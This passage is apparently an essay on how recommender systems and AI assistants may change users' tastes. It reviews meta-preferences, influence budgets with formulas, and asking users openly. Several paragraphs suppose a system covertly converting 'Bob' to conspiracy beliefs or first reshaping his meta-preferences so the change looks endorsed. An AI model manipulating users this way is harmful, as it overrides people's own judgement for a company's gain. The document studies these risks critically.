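The listener and Bob may differ in what they want to become. Preferences about one's own preferences are called meta-preferences. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that a recommender can't tell welcome changes from unwelcome ones without knowing a user's meta-preferences. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. A recommender that helped him like them would change his tastes in a way he wants, while one that only protected his current tastes might prevent that change.

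This resolves the cases that the numbers alone could not. The natural Bob doesn't want to become a conspiracy theorist, so the system should leave him alone. A listener who dislikes the composer but wishes they didn't would get the music. Ashton and Franklin also distinguish the change a person wants from the way they want it to happen. The listener might be happy to learn through concerts and explanations but object to an app that secretly added the composer to every playlist. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender that could predict such a change should ask for consent first, much as film ratings warn viewers about a film's content.

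The 2024 paper acknowledges that its framework leaves out such wishes, except where they affect how a person scores the system's actions. It suggests letting reward functions score changes from one set of tastes to another. For instance, the listener might score each of the first ten hearings at −5 and becoming a fan at 100. The total is 50, so even an assistant that served only the listener's initial tastes would play the music.

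But meta-preferences can change too. The influenced Bob may be proud of seeing through official lies and want to remain as he is. If the system asks about his meta-preferences after converting him, he will approve of what it did. It could also change his meta-preferences first, by persuading the natural Bob that a sensible person should want to question everything. Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender might do this to make a later change of taste look legitimate, and they do not know how easy it would be. They argue that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, though experiences such as chronic illness can alter them. If so, a system would need more time or effort to change them, but the designer would still have to decide which Bob's meta-preferences count.

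### A budget for influence

A designer who can't tell good changes from bad ones could limit how much the system may change anyone. *Constructive Alignment* proposes such limits, using a baseline policy $\pi_0$ for comparison. At each step, the gap between the tastes expected under the system's policy $\pi$ and those expected under the baseline is

$$\Delta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big),$$

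where $d$ is a measure of distance. The system must keep the sum of these gaps within an influence budget $B$, and each gap within a cap $\delta_{\max}$.

The case for a budget is that it limits the damage when the designers' judgement is wrong. They can stop a system from transforming Bob in a week without knowing whether conspiracy theories are bad for him. A slower change would also give Bob and the people around him time to notice it.

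The cap is meant to limit how fast Bob's tastes change, but $\Delta(t)$ measures how far they are from the baseline. On a scale from 0 (natural) to 1 (influenced), with inaction as the baseline, Bob starts at 0 and would stay there if the assistant did nothing. If his tastes moved by only 0.01 per step, they would exceed a cap of 0.1 after ten steps. To limit speed, the designers would have to compare the gap at one step with the gap at the next. The sum also keeps growing for as long as a change lasts. If a listener's fondness for a composer rose by 0.1 and stayed there for 50 steps, that would use up 5 units of the budget, as much as turning Bob into a complete conspiracy theorist for five steps.

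The gap also compares averages. A policy that converted Bob completely with probability 0.1 and otherwise left him alone would have an expected gap of 0.1. A cap at that level would permit that policy, so the designers would need to limit the chance of a large change as well as the average change. *Constructive Alignment* presents its formulas as a sketch and leaves the choice of distance, baseline and limits open.

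With inaction as the baseline, a budget small enough to protect Bob would also stop the listener from coming to love the composer. The paper proposes choosing a baseline that suits the setting, such as a human tutor in education. If a good music teacher would have brought the listener to love the composer anyway, an assistant that does the same uses none of the budget. But to protect Bob, the designers must then decide that his baseline should not be a friend who believes in conspiracies, which is again a judgement about which influences are good. The paper also accepts that inaction is the wrong baseline when a person is already on a harmful path, such as addiction.

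*Constructive Alignment* also forbids a system from increasing factual errors in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences. This condition separates the two cases better than the budget does, because conspiracy theories would usually violate it and learning to enjoy a composer would not. Someone must still decide what is true, and the condition doesn't help when tastes change without any false belief, as when a user comes to prefer an AI companion to friends. Another condition requires that people endorse what happened when they look back from the end. Both the listener and the influenced Bob would meet it.

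### Asking openly

Most recommenders infer what people want from what they do. Brown (2026) argues in *Recommended Selves* that clicks and viewing time reveal little about the desires people endorse on reflection. Someone who watches a video for twelve seconds may have enjoyed it, hated it, or looked away to talk to their spouse. Brown cites an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song that offered participants screen-time limits they could not easily override. Of the participants, 78% set limits and were still using them in the final weeks. The experiment cut screen time by 16%, or 22 minutes a day. The participants wanted to use their phones less, but a recommender that learned only from their use would have inferred the opposite.

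Without a way to say what they want, people have to train the recommender through their behaviour. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models users who are tempted by items that do them little good, such as a worker who wants calm music but can't resist a favourite singer. They can steer the recommender only by refusing tempting items now to get better ones later, which is worthwhile only if they plan far enough ahead. In the model, adding a button that takes a little effort to use and only signals disinterest greatly reduces how far ahead they must plan. The model holds users' interests fixed during a session, so it doesn't address which wishes should count if those wishes change.

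Brown suggests surveys, a choice of feeds from independent providers, and recommenders that users can talk to. If asked in advance, the natural Bob would refuse conspiracy theories, and the listener could ask for help with the composer. Openness also makes secret influence harder, especially if the system explains why it recommends each item. But if Bob is asked only after he has been influenced, he will say yes. Many users also ignore the controls platforms already give them, though Brown points out that this evidence doesn't cover the more ambitious tools he proposes.

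Asking first can also prevent changes that people would have welcomed. Brown describes the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realized that she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept recommending stories and music with lesbian or bisexual themes. She probably would not have requested those recommendations. A listener who has never heard of a composer can't ask for that composer's music either. Brown proposes that the system describe the pattern it has noticed and ask whether the user wants more. The description has to be accurate, because people draw conclusions about themselves from what they see. In one of his invented cases, a progressive Muslim woman sees conservative religious content and decides that she must be behaving like a conservative, when the system actually showed it to her because of the neighbourhood she lives in.

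### Doing without an optimum

The 2024 paper expresses cautious optimism, although it says there may be no correct judge. People usually do an acceptable job of helping friends whose wishes change, without a theory of whose wishes count. Societies also hold elections, although no method of combining people's preferences has every desirable property. An assistant might likewise make acceptable trade-offs without maximizing the right quantity.

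This view handles the test cases more easily than any of the eight formulas. A decent friend would not turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and might well play the composer's music to someone who had never asked for it. The friend would use what they know about the person and about what conspiracy theories tend to do to people's lives, and would stop the music if it was obviously unwelcome. Several ways of treating the same person may be acceptable, so the friend doesn't have to rank them all.

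An assistant differs from a friend because the company behind it may earn money by changing someone's tastes, while a friend usually gains nothing. The researchers warn that commercial incentives will often conflict with users' wellbeing. A company may also apply the same bad judgement to millions of people, rather than the few a friend would affect. People also disagree about what is acceptable. The researchers labelled the policies in their examples as desirable, undesirable or hard to assess, and warned that readers might disagree. They called converting Bob undesirable. They marked nudging Diana as hard to assess and leaving her alone as roughly acceptable, even though they had invented her and knew everything about her.

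Developers could start with influence that all of a person's possible selves would accept, and justify any influence beyond that. If an assistant could do nothing useful within that limit, the paper suggests considering whether to build it at all.
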